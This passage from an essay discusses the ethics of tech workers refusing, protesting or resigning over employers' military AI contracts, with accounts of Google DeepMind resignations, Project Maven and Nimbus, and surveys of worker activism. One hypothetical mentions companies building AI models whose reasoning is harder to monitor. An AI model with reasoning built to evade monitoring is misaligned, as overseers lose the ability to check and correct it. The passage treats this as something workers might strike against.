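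She appealed to both grounds. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) excerpts a letter in which she described pressure to deny who she was and said that no job was worth that. She also wrote that she no longer believed the technology would benefit society on balance, and she told Democracy Now! that Google was complicit in genocide. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. Google said in response to the resignations that it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, and that it has channels for raising concerns and rules against retaliation.

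Liguori's appeal to conscience doesn't depend on what armies do with Google's models. But to show that all her colleagues should leave, she would need evidence of how armies use them, and she admits that nobody has given staff a full list of the uses. The lack of a list isn't a very good defence for Google, because the company agreed to supply models for classified work that its own staff can't see. But without a list, it's hard for an employee to know whether her own work contributes to a wrong. Liguori's work on electricity grids contributed very little to any wrong, on almost any view.

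Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer whom Abdalla quotes, warns that organising "does not absolve you of complicity indefinitely". He is right about people whose daily work supports the harm. Liguori could more easily justify her year of organising, because her own project was harmless and she spent the time trying to change the company.

Turner resigned in June over the Pentagon deal. He accused the company of abandoning a founding commitment in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, which he published as turntrout. In his view, the deal did nothing to prevent "killer robots or mass spying." Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* reports that DeepMind pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and that Google removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract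 resignations* reports that Google has said its agreements contain conditions on weapons and surveillance. Departing staff think these conditions are weak. Under the reported wording, the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

Turner had spent his holidays on the alternative, writing a 25-page proposal for human control over the use of force and limits on AI profiling. He sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they never did. He concluded that a place in the discussions was worth little if it couldn't produce a single binding term.

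That is a reasonable test, though one failure doesn't prove that staying never works. Turner himself mentions a Bloomberg report that Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review. People who stayed presumably influenced that decision.

### Stopping work together

In 2018, Google's staff persuaded the company to change its position on a military contract. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, in an internal blog post. AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* describes colleagues' fears that the technology would be used to select people to kill. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that hundreds of employees signed a letter, several resigned, and management gave in after first refusing.

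The protests against Project Nimbus went worse for the workers. Nimbus is a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google told TIME that the contract was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services. On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale. Google fired about 28 people that week, and the protest group says it eventually fired about 50.

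Google said it dismissed these employees for occupying work spaces and making colleagues feel threatened and unsafe. Some replied that they had never entered the offices. They filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, but HR News found no report of an outcome. If Google's account is accurate, it objected to the occupation, not to anyone's refusal to work. Google's claim to control its offices gives it no reason to dismiss someone who stayed at home and declined to work on Nimbus.

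Abdalla studied how common such actions are and how well activists think they work. He searched an American newspaper archive for worker actions at Google and Microsoft, screened 11,859 articles, and found 153 actions. Leaks to the press made up 22 per cent of the actions, quiet internal protests such as petitions another 22 per cent, and lawsuits 16 per cent. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, at 28 per cent. Pro-Palestinian and anti-war actions together made up 14 per cent.

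He then asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare four actions at a time and pick those with the most and least impact and the most and least risk. They generally rated riskier actions as more effective, with a correlation of 0.58. They rated strikes and disruptive workplace actions highest among protests for both impact and risk. They rated quitting as risky but below average in impact, although they thought that quitting in protest achieved much more than leaving quietly, with only slightly more risk.

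Only five people rated the full set, and newspapers choose which protests to cover. The ratings also reflect activists' beliefs, so they can't show that a strike would have stopped the Pentagon deal. Abdalla uses his findings to argue that the movement needs a more radical wing, partly because it would make moderates look reasonable. He concedes that the research on this is mixed and that radicals can discredit a whole movement.

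Abdalla thinks workers succeed less often now because companies retaliate more and sign contracts they can't cancel under pressure from staff. By contrast, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2026 that AI researchers have unusual bargaining power. They don't need to win a union election to get some legal protection, since any two employees who act together over working conditions already have it. He thinks they hardly need even that protection, because a company can't replace a dozen top researchers, worth tens of millions of dollars each, as easily as it can replace striking baristas.

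Alexander also suggests that employees could help companies escape the race they complain about. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build one first. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike against the same design. If both groups refused, neither company would fall behind the other. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it, and that such a deal might be borderline legal.

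Turner was less confident about large groups. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care about losing one or two people it couldn't replace. He also worried that the company could break up a coalition by offering its senior members huge retention bonuses. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that anyone would act. A standing organisation would help, because members who had agreed beforehand what they would refuse would have a better idea of who would join them, and each refusal would be more likely to be decisive.

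When Google's staff withdraw their labour, they don't overrule an elected government on defence, because the Pentagon can still buy from OpenAI and others. If a few hundred well-paid engineers could overrule it, that would be a serious objection to their refusal. The objection becomes stronger as employees of other companies join in, so strikers across the industry need better evidence than one person who refuses alone. Engineers can meet that standard if they stop a release because it recommends lethal doses, but probably not if they stop one because they dislike the customer's politics.

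### When the cost excuses obedience

An employee has no duty to ruin her career by campaigning against her employer. Duties to help others give way when the burden is too heavy, and organising, resigning in public and lobbying are mainly ways of helping. A duty not to injure people gives way much less easily. If someone threatens to bankrupt an engineer unless she poisons a stranger, she still may not do it. English law goes further and rejects duress as a defence to murder even when the threat is death.

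Losing her job therefore doesn't make it permissible to release the lethal model. Her own losses count for more when the harm is uncertain, as with the training run. They add to *C*, the loss from refusing wrongly, which raises the threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a week's delay, the threshold is 1 per cent before her own losses are counted. If her dismissal would make refusing wrongly three times as bad, the threshold rises to 3/102, about 2.9 per cent. A larger personal loss gives her a reason to want somewhat better evidence, but it doesn't change the answer much when the possible harm is that large.

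Even when an employee fails in a duty to refuse, other people may have little reason to blame her. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people organising tech workers in the United States for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025). They point out that many engineers there hold visas that depend on their employer, which makes it harder for them to change jobs or speak out. An engineer on such a visa has a strong excuse for giving in if dismissal would send him back to a country where the police are looking for him. His excuse is weaker if he would return to a good job near his parents.

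Parents who worry about losing the family's income aren't merely being selfish, because they owe their children support. But that duty covers food, a home and schooling, not a particular house or a private school. Financial need is also only a temporary excuse. An engineer who left the result out of the report in March because she couldn't pay the rent should have looked for another job by September, and she should correct the report as soon as she can afford to.

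Losing shares is rarely much of an excuse for failing to refuse. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, so some employees could give up fortunes by leaving early. Most of them would still be better off than almost everyone their work affects. Someone who has already borrowed against those shares to pay for a parent's medical care has a stronger excuse.

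Chiodo treats threats and bonuses as two ends of one scale, since both change how much money an employee has. He notes that dismissal can cost her only her current salary, while a bonus has no upper limit, and asks students whether they would do a legal but questionable task for $1,000, $1 million or $1 trillion. He expects nearly everyone to agree at some amount. This may be a good account of temptation, but not of excuses, because even an offer of a billion dollars doesn't force anyone to accept it.

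### Whether well-paid workers owe more

High pay raises what others can ask of an employee mainly because it makes refusing easier to afford. Suppose the engineer has saved $600,000 and her family spends $10,000 a month, so she could go five years without a salary. A contractor with the same expenses and $15,000 in savings would run out of money in about six weeks. Both have the same duty not to release the lethal model, but the engineer has a much weaker excuse for releasing it, and others can reasonably ask her to do more to stop the release after she refuses.

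Scarce skills have a similar effect and also make a refusal more likely to work. They help less when someone objects to the whole industry, because the employers who would pay most for those skills may be doing what the person objects to. Coxon had worked for two of the leading companies and criticised both. Turner says he left without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

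Many people enter the industry without putting ethics first. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. When respondents ranked six factors by how much they mattered in a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About 65 per cent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

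Among respondents who had applied to a company whose conduct conflicted with their stated concerns, only 55 per cent said, when asked about the conflict, that they were now less likely to apply. Some of the others cited salary and prestige, and one would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Others thought that every large company did such things, or said that the company would just hire somebody else.

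The sample is small and unrepresentative. A graduate with no job offers also has a better excuse than an engineer with five years of savings. One result is more encouraging for organisers. Thirty per cent of respondents were concerned or strongly concerned about military use of their work, but they estimated that only 17 per cent of their field felt the same. If employees underestimate their colleagues' concern in the same way, they will also underestimate the chance that others would join a refusal.

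### What others owe the few who refuse

A company may have thousands of staff, but the instruction reaches only the engineer and perhaps three others. It seems unfair that they should lose their jobs to protect millions of people who risk nothing.

In *Commentary On Occupational Health*, the philosopher John Dilworth describes a manager called Dan who suspects that his factory is endangering its workers, but whose supervisor keeps him from finding out. Dilworth thinks that Dan must be ready to lose his job, much as a police officer must accept some risk of getting shot. He asks whether this demands heroism, and answers that Dan keeps his duty but society acquires a duty to make sure he risks as little as possible by fulfilling it. Dilworth says laws should protect people like Dan and threaten the careers of people who obstruct them.

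This seems right about where the unfairness lies. The person who would receive the lethal dose didn't create the engineer's predicament, and she can't justifiably escape it by causing his death. Her complaint is against the people who benefit from her refusal but leave her to bear all the losses. They can address it with money or legal protection, but not by telling her to go ahead with the release.

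Lawmakers have the greatest duty to help, because they can spread the burden of a refusal across everyone it protects. They could extend whistleblower protections to employees who refuse harmful instructions, and give dismissed workers on visas enough time to find another employer. Without clear rules, refusers have to fight expensive individual cases. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* describes one such case, brought by an engineer who had leafleted colleagues about Google's work with Israel. He says Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and wrongly treated him as having resigned. Google DeepMind says his account "does not accurately reflect the facts".

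Companies owe their staff a way to object without endangering their careers. Google says it already has one. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind in October, says employees are afraid to speak because their contracts forbid them from publicly criticising the company. Both could be true, since a private channel is of little use to someone who thinks the people running it have already decided.

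Colleagues can help most directly, by contributing to a fund for people who lose their salaries. Engineers with savings can also refuse first so that those on visas don't have to. At the very least, a colleague who has read the conversation about the dose shouldn't take over the release, because he has the same duty to the users as the engineer had.
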